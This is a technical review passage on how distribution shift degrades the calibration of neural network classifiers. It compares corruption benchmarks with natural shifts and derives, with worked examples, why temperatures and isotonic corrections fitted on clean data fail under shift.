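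The type of corruption mattered about as much as its severity. At severity 5 on CIFAR-10, the plain network's ECE was below 21.2% for a quarter of the types and above 41.5% for another quarter. This gap of about 20 points is nearly as large as the rise in average ECE from severity 1 to severity 5. Ensembles varied just as much, from 5.5% at the lower quartile to 25.5% at the upper. Their ECE was about 8 points lower than that of temperature scaling at the median, but under 4 points lower at the upper quartile, so an ensemble of small networks was still badly overconfident on the worst corruptions. On ImageNet, the ensemble's upper quartile at severity 5 was 12.6%, against 23.6% for temperature scaling.

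A forecast that gave each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of 0.1%, whatever the image, would have a Brier score of 0.999. At severity 5, the plain network's upper quartile was 1.052, so its probabilities were worse than this uninformative forecast on at least a quarter of the corruption types. The same was true after temperature scaling, with an upper quartile of 1.027. The ensemble's upper quartile was 0.989, slightly better than the uninformative forecast.

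### Advertising and text

The Criteo task is to predict whether a user will click on an ad, and about a quarter of the records are clicks. Each record has 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To create shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical value with a random one with a probability that they raised in steps. This roughly imitates how category codes appear and disappear over time in real data.

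Here temperature scaling was worse than no correction, with a median ECE of 11.3% against 9.7% and a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385. A fitted temperature below 1 would produce this pattern, because it raises confidence, which was already too high on the shifted records. So a correction chosen on clean data can worsen calibration under shift as well as lose its effect.

The ensemble's median ECE, 10.0%, was no better than the plain network's, but its Brier score, 0.366, was the best of all the methods. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the rise in Brier scores on Criteo came from the reliability term, and that ensembles had a lower reliability term than the other methods over most of the range. Reliability squares the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so the ensemble probably had fewer large gaps and more small ones. Dropout had the lowest ECE,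 and it overtook the ensemble on the Brier score once the replacement probability passed 60%.

A program that gave every ad a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of about 0.375, so the plain network was worse than a constant guess at no fewer than half of the shift levels. SVI had an ECE of 25.4% at every quartile, which is what a network would get by predicting "no click" with near certainty for every record. Ovadia and colleagues reported that SVI was hard to train on this task and on ImageNet, and they left it out of the ImageNet comparison.

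Random replacement also differs from real drift because it removes information from the input evenly and at random. A new advertising season brings meaningful new codes, and users may respond differently to the old ones. The Criteo results show how the methods behave when features become noise, but may be little help in predicting how they behave when the relation between features and clicks changes.

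The text experiment has no ECE for shifted data because the shifted posts came from the ten topics the network had not trained on, so none of its predictions could be correct. Only ensembles gave consistently more spread-out probabilities on the unfamiliar topics, and temperature scaling made little difference.

### Later networks and other kinds of image

The image networks in the 2019 benchmark were ResNets, one only 20 layers deep, each trained on a single labelled data set. Most networks now in use are larger and first train on far more images, so it matters whether the trend holds for them. It also matters whether it holds for images other than everyday photographs.

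The size of the effect varies a good deal between studies, even for the same architecture. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) reports that an uncorrected 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet-C had an average ECE of 5.99% over clean images and severities 1 to 4, and 11.45% at severity 5. The 50-layer ResNet of Ovadia and colleagues averaged 19.4% at severity 5, according to Krishnan and Tickoo. Differences in training, in the choice of corruption types or in the grouping of predictions could all contribute. Both studies found that calibration was worst at the highest severity, but the ECE from one study is a poor guide to the ECE of another network with the same architecture.

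Satellite images show the same trend as cloud cover increases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, on satellite photographs with increasing cloud. At cloud severity 3, one model had an ECE of 40.0%, and a temperature fitted on clear images left it at 40.3%. Ensembles only partly reduced the error. Replacing the usual final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues found a Gaussian process last layer no better than last-layer dropout or SVI on CIFAR-10, so the benefit may depend on the features the layer receives.

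In medical imaging, the effect of corrupted inputs on calibration depends on the task. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measures how much ECE rises when researchers corrupt the input to medical image encoders, which turn an image into features for a classifier. On retinal photographs, the ECE of one encoder, LLaVA-Med, rose by 12.8 points on average and by 41.8 points in the worst case. On skin lesions, two encoders still ranked cases well while their ECE rose by 11.3 and 9.4 points. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 3.8 points. Across 43 pairings of encoder and data set, loss of ranking ability and loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

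Some recent models do not follow the trend. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that a group of current image models had a lower ECE on ImageNet-C than on clean images, while the ECE of older models rose as expected. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was still underconfident under severe corruption.

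## Synthetic corruptions compared with natural shifts

Corruption tests change only the quality of an image. Data from a new hospital or a later year usually differ in several ways at once, so researchers also test classifiers on new, unmodified data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if existing images were altered to test robustness.

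### What each kind of test controls

Because a corruption test reuses the same images, the mix of classes and any errors in the original labels stay the same, and the five severities provide a scale. Natural test sets have none of these controls:

| Test set | Contents | What differs from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | later collection, small unplanned differences |
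| CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 | small photographs from repeats of the CIFAR-10 procedure | the same |
| ImageNet-R | sculptures, paintings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes | style, class mix |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 web photographs in 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong | selection by error, class mix |
| Camelyon17 | patches of lymph node tissue from five Dutch hospitals | hospital, staining |
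| FMoW | satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use | year, region |
| iWildCam | wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | camera location, class mix |

The last three belong to WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice. Each WILDS data set is drawn from separate sources, such as hospitals or cameras, called domains. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) uses seven WILDS problems with between 5 and 120,000 domains. Their data include images, product reviews, computer code and molecules.

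Labeling errors in a new test set can make a calibrated classifier look overconfident. If 4% of the labels are wrong, a calibrated classifier that is right on 80% of the images will score about 77% and look overconfident by 3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore used only test sets that people had checked thoroughly. They also cite an experiment in which people classified ImageNet-V2 about as accurately as the original ImageNet, so its photographs are probably not much harder in themselves.

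A change in the set of classes also complicates the comparison. ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the fair baseline is clean ImageNet images of the same 200 classes, which Taori and colleagues used for accuracy. For calibration, the researcher must also decide whether to include the other 800 logits in the softmax. Leaving them out raises the probability of every remaining class, so the same network can have a different ECE on the same images.

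A natural test set can also have many images but few independent examples of a shift. Camelyon17 has about 450,000 patches, but they come from 50 slides, ten from each hospital. The usual test set is the 85,054 patches from one hospital, which the benchmark's designers chose because its patches looked the most different from the rest. That many patches give a precise estimate of ECE for that hospital, but little information about how much ECE would vary across other hospitals.

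### Test sets selected by a model's errors

ImageNet-A consists of downloaded labelled photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection makes even a perfectly calibrated classifier look badly overconfident. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. On the 20 wrong predictions alone, accuracy is zero and average confidence is still 80%, so ECE is 80%. For the ResNet-50 used to select the images, ECE always equals its average confidence on them, because its accuracy is zero in every confidence bin.

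Other networks are affected to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. For more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. So part of newer networks' advantage on ImageNet-A comes from how the test set was built, which matters when a study compares them with a ResNet-50. *Beyond Overconfidence* does this, including a ResNet-50 among its older models.

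### Accuracy under corruptions and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether models that withstand synthetic shifts also withstand natural ones. Accuracy on the shifted set is a poor measure of this, because a model that is better on clean images is usually better on shifted images too. They therefore fitted a line, on a transformed scale, that predicts the shifted accuracy of ordinary models from their clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that line:

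$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the fitted prediction. Suppose ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy score 68% on the new images, and those with 90% score 80%. A model that goes from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of 7 points, while one that goes from 90% to 76% has −4 points, although its shifted accuracy is higher.

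On ImageNet-V2, the line fitted ordinary models almost perfectly. Among models that used a robustness method or extra training data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. For robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes that an attacker computes to cause errors, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness on ImageNet-V2 better than the average over all corruptions did. But models trained on images with those corruptions were not much more robust to natural shifts.

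Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points. ImageNet-R was a partial exception, where a network trained with two kinds of artificial image modification, DeepAugment and AugMix, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. So artificial changes to the training images can help when the natural shift is a large change of style.

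These results are about accuracy, which can fall without any loss of calibration, so calibration has to be measured separately. The models also date from 2020 or earlier.

### Calibration on re-collected photographs

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, measured calibration on three of the re-collected sets. They tested a VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on the CIFAR sets and a 50-layer ResNet on the ImageNet sets, without any post-hoc correction. The CIFAR figures are averages over three training runs. All values are percentages:

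| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 4.8 | 98.5 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 85.9 | 11.3 | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 80.6 | 16.3 | 96.9 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 3.4 | 79.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 8.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |

Here, AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It fell on every shifted set, so confidence also became less useful for finding mistakes.

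The fourth column estimates average confidence, which the study did not list, by adding ECE to accuracy. This sum equals average confidence if every group of predictions is overconfident, because ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy, as in the scanner example. Singh and colleagues' networks came close to this condition. On ImageNet, for example, 80 of 100 groups had an accuracy no higher than their confidence.

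On the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, the CIFAR network's accuracy fell by 7.8 and 13.2 points, while its confidence fell by less than 2 points on each. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell by 12.7 points and confidence by about 8. Overfitting may explain the difference. The CIFAR-10 networks classified 99.99% of their training images correctly, which pushes confidence towards 100%, while the ImageNet networks classified only 77.9% correctly.

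Calibration errors on the two re-collected CIFAR sets are similar in size to those of the 20-layer ResNet in the 2019 benchmark at corruption severities 1 to 3. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that photographs that look ordinary to a person can harm calibration as much as visible noise or blur.

### New hospitals and regions

A classifier can be calibrated on pooled data from several hospitals without being calibrated at any of them. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the pooled rate can still be 90%. The difference suggests that the classifier relies on a feature whose link to the illness varies by hospital, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.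 This is a reason to expect unreliable predictions at a third hospital.

Wald and colleagues proved that if a simple linear model with normally distributed features is calibrated in enough different domains, it gives no weight to the unstable features and so is calibrated in new domains too. The proof requires more than twice as many domains as unstable features, excludes rare degenerate cases, and assumes unlimited data. They present it as motivation for their method, not as a guarantee for neural networks.

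They then tested on WILDS whether better calibration across the training domains leads to better accuracy in new ones. On Camelyon17, they trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth, with four training runs per method:

| Method | Accuracy at the fifth hospital | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.7% | 14.4 |
| Recalibration on pooled data from the four hospitals | 71.2% | 8.9 |
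| Fine-tuning with a penalty for miscalibration at each hospital | 75.8% | 4.9 |

Recalibration can change accuracy here because there are only two classes, so a correction that moves a score from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the predicted class. On FMoW, the same fine-tuning raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.6% to 44.2%.

The results give each method's accuracy in the new domains and its ECE on the training domains. They support a link between calibration at known hospitals and accuracy at a new one, but don't show how much ECE rises there. With standard training, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across networks that differed only in their random seed. This suggests that, in studies of natural shift generally, an ECE from a single run could be far from typical.

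*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports ECE on the new hospital itself. It introduces a training method that encourages a network to rely on features that stay stable across domains. The method had an ECE of 2.36% on Camelyon17, the lowest in the comparison, without using data from the new hospital to train the network. On FMoW and iWildCam, it was competitive but not always best.

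Many medical tests of shift still use artificial distortions. For skin photographs, *Beyond Overconfidence* added black corners and written characters to the usual noise and blur. These additions occur in clinical images, so they are more realistic than ImageNet-C's corruptions, but they are still applied to a fixed image. On new scanners, the mammography systems ranked cases about as well as before, but their scores moved. A test that destroys image detail may not reproduce this. *Beyond Accuracy* similarly notes that its artificial clouds on satellite images approximate real shifts but do not replace them.

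### Language classifiers on new data sets

For text, researchers usually train on one data set and test on another with the same task. Desai and Durrett, in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), did this with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of 110 million parameters each that had first trained on large amounts of general text. They trained each model further on three tasks and tested it on a familiar and an unfamiliar data set:

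| Task | Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | SNLI | MNLI, from a wider range of sources |
| Decide whether two texts mean the same | pairs of questions from Quora | pairs of texts from Twitter |
| Choose the most plausible continuation of a situation from four options | SWAG | HellaSWAG |

Wald and colleagues cite Desai and Durrett's study as evidence that BERT is miscalibrated across its training and test data, in the same direction as image classifiers. But Desai and Durrett chose tasks on which accuracy falls substantially between data sets, so their study tests hard shifts rather than typical ones.

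HellaSWAG has the same problem as ImageNet-A. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022) describes how it was built by adversarial filtering, which keeps questions that existing models find hard. Errors by similar models are therefore partly built in. Taori and colleagues show that such difficulty can disappear quickly. SWAG was also filtered against models, and at its release the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

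### Direction, size and ranking

Corruption tests seem to predict the direction of the change well. The gap between average confidence and accuracy changes under shift by

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = \text{loss of accuracy} - \text{loss of confidence}.$$

In nearly all of these studies, accuracy falls by more than confidence, so the gap moves towards overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* tested the same six networks on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, and each network's ECE changed in the same direction on both. For three networks, ECE rose with corruption severity and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points on ImageNet-V2. The other three were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell in both tests, by 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2.

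The size of the gap transfers less well. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corruptions with subtype shift, in which the broad classes stay the same but the kinds of object within them are new, as when a network that learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on others. Natural shifts have no severity scale, so the study matches them to corruptions by accuracy loss. It applies each corruption to images of the familiar subtypes at all five severities, then interpolates to the severity at which accuracy falls as much as it does on the new subtypes. At equal accuracy loss, corruptions lowered average confidence by 17.3 points and new subtypes by only 9.9, so by the formula above, the new subtypes left the networks about 7 points more overconfident than the corruptions did.

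A likely reason is that noise and blur weaken the features a network relies on, which lowers its confidence, while a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed can still contain features that strongly suggest some class. The direction was the same on every data set in the study, but some comparisons used few corruptions. On one data set, only 3 of the 15 corruption types could be matched, because most of the others lowered accuracy more at severity 1 than the new subtypes did. Subtype shift is also only one kind of natural shift. Even so, the result means that a corruption test can understate how overconfident a network will be on clear images of unfamiliar things.

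The ranking of methods is the least reliable part. Singh and colleagues also trained their networks in four ways that tend to lower confidence. Label smoothing sets the training target for the right class slightly below 100%. Entropy regularisation rewards spread-out probabilities, mixup trains on blends of two images, and focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. The table gives the ECE of each, in percent:

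| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Label smoothing | 3.9 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Entropy regularisation | 4.3 | 10.2 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Mixup | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Focal loss | 3.5 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 8.2 | 4.8 |

Focal loss had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 but a much higher ECE than label smoothing and mixup on both re-collected sets. On ImageNet, label smoothing and focal loss gave worse calibration than standard training on the original images but better calibration on ImageNet-V2, probably because they had made the networks underconfident. Label smoothing lowered ECE on CIFAR-10.1 but also reduced AUROC from 86.2% to 77.4%, so its confidences were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

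The ranking of calibration methods can also change between corruptions and natural shifts. The 2025 study of frequency-aware gradient rectification reports that classifiers trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image, were well calibrated on corrupted images but poorly calibrated on WILDS. That study proposes a competing method, but Roschewitz and colleagues, who did not propose one, found that a method with leading results on corruption benchmarks was no better on natural shifts than temperature scaling with the same extra data. Anyone choosing a method for a new hospital or camera should therefore compare the candidates on labelled data from at least one source that the classifier did not train on.

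## Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails on shifted data

Temperature scaling lowered ECE on most corrupted images in the 2019 benchmark, but it removed a smaller share of the error where the error was largest, and it made calibration worse on the advertising data. The calibration set only shows how one classifier behaves on one distribution, so these problems can occur even when the fitting procedure works correctly. When the distribution changes, the accuracy of predictions at a given confidence can change, and the best temperature usually changes too. If a stream mixes clean and shifted inputs, there may be no single temperature that suits both.

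### The same confidence on a different mix of inputs

Suppose a classifier sorts scans into two classes and gives every prediction 80% confidence. It is right on 90% of sharp scans and on 50% of grainy ones. In a calibration set with three sharp scans for every grainy one, accuracy is

$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%,$$

so the classifier is perfectly calibrated and needs no correction. A second hospital has one sharp scan for every three grainy ones. Accuracy there is 60%, and the classifier is overconfident by 20 points. No scan has a new label or a new prediction. Only the mix is different.

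In general, let $r(x)$ be the chance that the classifier is right on input $x$, and $C(x)$ its confidence. The accuracy of predictions at confidence $p$ is then an average over all the inputs that receive that confidence:

$$\text{acc}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(X) \mid C(X) = p\,\bigr].$$

Covariate shift leaves $r(x)$ unchanged but changes the weight of each $x$ in the average. In the example, accuracy at 80% confidence can be anywhere between 50% and 90%, depending on the mix of sharp and grainy scans. Finer grouping by confidence would not reveal this dependence, because both kinds of scan have the same confidence. An ECE of zero on the calibration set is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier will do on a different mix.

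Pampari and Ermon (2020) point out in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that a classifier avoids this problem if it has learned the true probability for each input. Every prediction at 80% confidence then has an 80% chance of being right, so any mix of them averages 80%. Few real classifiers do this, and calibration requires only that the average be right.

Covariate shift can also leave calibration unchanged. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the outcome rate at every level of confidence stays the same if, and only if, the average true probability among the inputs at that level stays the same. This is a weaker condition than an unchanged input distribution. In their example, the inputs follow a bell curve centred on −0.5 before the shift and on 0.5 after it, and both the classifier's probability and the true probability are symmetric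 around zero. Inputs of −1 and 1 both receive a probability of 75% and have a true probability of 50%, so it makes no difference to calibration which of them is more common, and the classifier is as badly calibrated after the shift as before.

That example depends on a symmetry that real data need not have. Still, the theorem explains why the size of a shift does not reliably predict how much calibration degrades. A large change in the inputs does no harm if predictions on all inputs at each confidence level are equally likely to be correct, but a small change can do a lot of harm if it makes the less reliable inputs more common.

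### How errors determine the best temperature

The temperature that suits a data set follows from the loss that temperature scaling minimises, which in terms of $\beta = 1/T$ is

$$L(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\beta z_{i,y_i} - \log \sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}}\Bigr],$$

where $z_{i,y_i}$ is the logit of the right class. The derivative of the second term is the average logit under the scaled probabilities $p_{ik}$. At the minimum the whole derivative is zero, which gives

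$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}.$$

The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is what that average would be if each class occurred with the probability the temperature-scaled classifier assigns it.

Only the left side depends on the labels. If a classifier makes more errors with the same logits, the correct class more often has one of the lower logits, and the left side falls. The right side must then fall too, which requires a higher $T$ because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, the slope of the expected logit in $\beta$ is the variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, which is never negative.

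For example, ten inputs might all have logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the right class having the top logit in five cases, the middle one in three and the lowest in two. The average logit of the right class is then 1.3, and the best temperature is the one at which the expected logit under the predicted probabilities is also 1.3. The expected logit is 1.58 at $T = 1$ and 1.32 at $T = 2$, so the best temperature is about 2.1. If shift changes the counts to four, three and three, the average falls to 1.1 and the best temperature rises to about 6.6. One extra error in ten triples the best temperature because the probabilities are already flat, so a large change in $T$ has little effect on them.

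With two classes and the same gap $g$ between the logits of every input, the condition reduces to a simple formula. The confidence has to equal the accuracy $a$, which happens at

$$T = \frac{g}{\ln\bigl(a/(1-a)\bigr)}.$$

The denominator is the log-odds of a correct answer. As accuracy approaches 50%, chance level for two classes, the log-odds approach zero and the best temperature grows without limit. In the scan example, a confidence of 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the two logits. The best temperature is 1 at the first hospital and 3.4 at the second, even though the logits are the same.

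Mattei and Loureiro also describe choosing $T$ so that the average confidence on the calibration set equals the accuracy there. When the gaps are equal, this gives the same temperature as the formula. Both rules match the classifier's confidence to its accuracy on the calibration set, so switching between them does not protect against shift.

### An overconfident and an underconfident classifier

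A shift usually changes the logits as well as the accuracy. Networks tend to produce smaller gaps between logits on degraded images, so their confidence falls even at a fixed temperature, but it may not fall far enough to match the accuracy. The table applies the formula to two invented classifiers, one overconfident on clean data and the other underconfident. Each keeps the temperature fitted on its clean data.

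| | Overconfident: clean | Overconfident: shifted | Underconfident: clean | Underconfident: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Raw confidence | 98% | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| Confidence after scaling | 90% | 84% | 90% | 85% |
| Temperature fitted on clean data | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Best temperature | 1.82 | 3.54 | 0.68 | 1.09 |

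After the shift, temperature scaling still reduces the overconfident classifier's gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 points to 14. To remove the rest, the temperature would have to be almost twice as high.

For the underconfident classifier, the fitted temperature makes calibration worse on the shifted data. On clean data it correctly raises confidence from 82% to 90%. On the shifted data, accuracy is 75% and the raw confidence of 77% is only 2 points too high, because the drop in accuracy has cancelled the original underconfidence. The fitted temperature raises confidence to 85%, 10 points above the accuracy.

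A temperature fitted on clean data stays correct under shift only if the logit gap shrinks in proportion to the log-odds of a correct answer. The overconfident classifier's gap would have to fall from 4 to 1.54, but it fell only to 3. The underconfident classifier's gap would have to fall from 1.5 to 0.75, but it fell only to 1.2. Both classifiers therefore need a higher temperature after the shift. A clean temperature above 1 lowers confidence, but not enough. A clean temperature below 1 raises confidence, which is the wrong direction once the shift has removed the underconfidence.

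Temperatures fitted on clean data reduce calibration error under shift for some networks and increase it for others. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fitted temperatures on clean ImageNet images and tested them on corrupted ones. Scaling lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 13.0% to 4.9%, but raised that of EfficientNetB7 from 9.2% to 13.5% and that of MobileNetv2 from 6.3% to 14.3%. Fitted temperatures below 1 would explain the two increases. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that temperature scaling also increased the calibration error of EVA, a recent image model that is underconfident on clean images, at the two highest severities.

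A temperature below 1 can sometimes help on shifted data. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that temperatures tuned on ImageNet made a ResNet worse on ImageNet-C but helped ensembles of more than three networks, whose tuned temperatures were below 1. Those ensembles were presumably still underconfident on many of the corrupted images.

Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \geq 1$ as a safeguard when the calibration set is small, so that scaling can never raise confidence. This limit would have prevented the harm to the underconfident classifier in the table, but would have left it 8 points underconfident on clean data. Whether to use it depends on how much shifted data the classifier will receive and whether overconfidence is worse than underconfidence.

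### Why confidence falls too little

The worked examples assume that the logit gap shrinks too slowly. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives this behaviour for a simple graph neural network. Such a network classifies linked items, for example papers that cite one another, and here it does so by averaging the features of each item's neighbours. With two classes, the averaged score of an item in the first class has

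$$\text{mean } (2h-1)\,r \quad \text{and} \quad \text{variance } \frac{4h(1-h)\,r^2 + \sigma^2}{d}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of links that join items of the same class, $r$ measures how far apart the classes are, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the features and $d$ is the number of neighbours. Items in the other class have the same variance and the opposite mean.

A calibrated network turns the score into log-odds by multiplying it by a factor proportional to the mean divided by the variance. After a shift the right factor is different, but the network keeps using the old one. If it assigns log-odds of $t$ to its answer, then

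$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the new factor divided by the old one. The network is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. In both cases, the best temperature is $1/\kappa$.

For instance, let $r$ and $\sigma^2$ both be 1, and let the share of same-class links fall from 80% to 70% while the number of neighbours stays the same. The mean score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the network becomes less confident. But a given score is also weaker evidence than before, since $\kappa$ is 0.59, and the network doesn't adjust for this. Predictions at 90% confidence are right only 79% of the time, and the best temperature rises from 1 to 1.68.

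In this model one new temperature restores calibration completely, because $\kappa$ is the same for every item. The formula assumes a linear network and many neighbours per item. Bahi also tested the idea on five real graphs, and a single temperature recovered calibration on all five. That temperature was chosen using the new labels, and finding it without them was difficult.

How the best temperature changes under shift is less well documented for images. Studies of image corruptions usually report the ECE after scaling, not the best temperature at each severity. Deep image networks may also respond differently to different corruptions, in which case $\kappa$ would depend on the corruption.

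### One temperature for a mixed stream

A hospital that buys a new scanner may keep the old one, so clean and shifted scans arrive together. Suppose that half of the inputs are like the clean data of the overconfident classifier in the table (a gap of 4, 90% accuracy) and half are like its shifted data (a gap of 3, 70% accuracy). Suppose also that the hospital has labels for a sample of this stream. The best single temperature is then about 2.39:

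| | Accuracy | Confidence at $T = 2.39$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean half | 90% | 84% | 6 points too low |
| Shifted half | 70% | 78% | 8 points too high |
| Whole stream | 80% | 81% | 1 point too high |

Average confidence over the whole stream is close to accuracy, but ECE is about 7% because the classifier is underconfident on scans from the old scanner and overconfident on scans from the new one. The best temperature also depends on the mix of scans, ranging from 1.82 when all are clean to 3.54 when all are shifted. A temperature that suited the stream in the month the new scanner was bought will be wrong once the old one is retired.

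Tomani and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They fitted temperatures on images ranging from clean to so noisy that accuracy fell to chance. These temperatures worked well under strong shift, but on clean and slightly shifted ImageNet images, ECE was about as high as without correction. They attributed this to temperature scaling's lack of expressive power, since one parameter has to describe the network's behaviour at every level of shift.

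### Errors that no temperature can correct

Temperature scaling has limits even without a shift. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies data in which some inputs could belong to more than one class. In its simplest case, the classes come in pairs, and each class's interval on a line partly overlaps its partner's. In the overlap, the correct probability is 50% for each class in the pair.

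Chidambaram and Ge consider networks that fit every training example with a clear margin and whose logits change little near each one. Where the classes overlap, such a network confidently predicts the class of the nearest training example. They prove that no temperature corrects this overconfidence, even one chosen with full knowledge of the true distribution. For a fixed amount of overlap, the error of the best-scaled network grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as does the error of a uniform guess.

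As a simplified example, suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives one class a high logit and the other 999 the same low logit, on inputs that are equally likely to belong to the top class or to one particular other class. The best temperature for these inputs correctly gives the top class 50%, but it divides the remaining 50% equally among the other 999 classes. The second possible class therefore gets about 0.05% instead of 50%. Temperature scaling can't raise its probability above that of the other low-logit classes, because their logits are all equal.

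The top-label confidence is correct in this calculation, so ECE would not show the problem. Chidambaram and Ge measure error over the full vector of probabilities. Their experiments agree with the theory. On two overlapping clouds of points, standard training followed by temperature scaling got worse quickly as the overlap grew. The same happened on image benchmarks when they added wrong labels, which makes the classes overlap. Training with mixup degraded much less.

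The theorem concerns overlap in the training distribution, so it doesn't directly cover photographs that become ambiguous only through blur at test time. But it suggests how accuracy can differ between inputs with the same confidence. A network with similar margins inside and outside the overlap is right about half the time inside it and almost always outside it. For such a network, a shift that brings in more ambiguous inputs lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, as a larger share of grainy scans does.

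### Isotonic regression, splines and other flexible corrections

Since a single temperature is so limited, a more flexible correction seems an obvious improvement. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence $c_i$ with $f(c_i)$, where $f$ is a step function that never decreases. It chooses the steps that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(c_i) - o_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose that five predictions have confidences of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and that the second, fourth and fifth are right. The accuracies 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 are out of order in the middle, so isotonic regression pools the second and third predictions and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With thousands of examples the steps follow the true accuracy at each confidence closely. With only a few they follow chance, as when two right answers at the top produce a confidence of 100%.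 Spline calibration fits a smooth curve in place of the steps.

However closely they fit the calibration data, these methods give all inputs with the same confidence the same corrected value. Isotonic regression fitted on the first hospital's scans maps 80% to 80%, which is off by 20 points at the second hospital. More calibration data from the first hospital would make that estimate more precise but would not reduce the error at the second.

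Pampari and Ermon demonstrate the failure on artificial data. They drew training and test inputs from two distributions with different shapes but the same labeling rule, and trained a small network that learned the rule imperfectly. After isotonic regression on held-out training data, 70% to 80% of the training-distribution inputs with predicted probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, as calibration requires. In the test distribution, nearly 100% of the inputs in that band were positive. Shift had made the network underconfident there, though it usually makes networks overconfident. Over all the test data, the corrected network could be worse calibrated than the uncorrected one.

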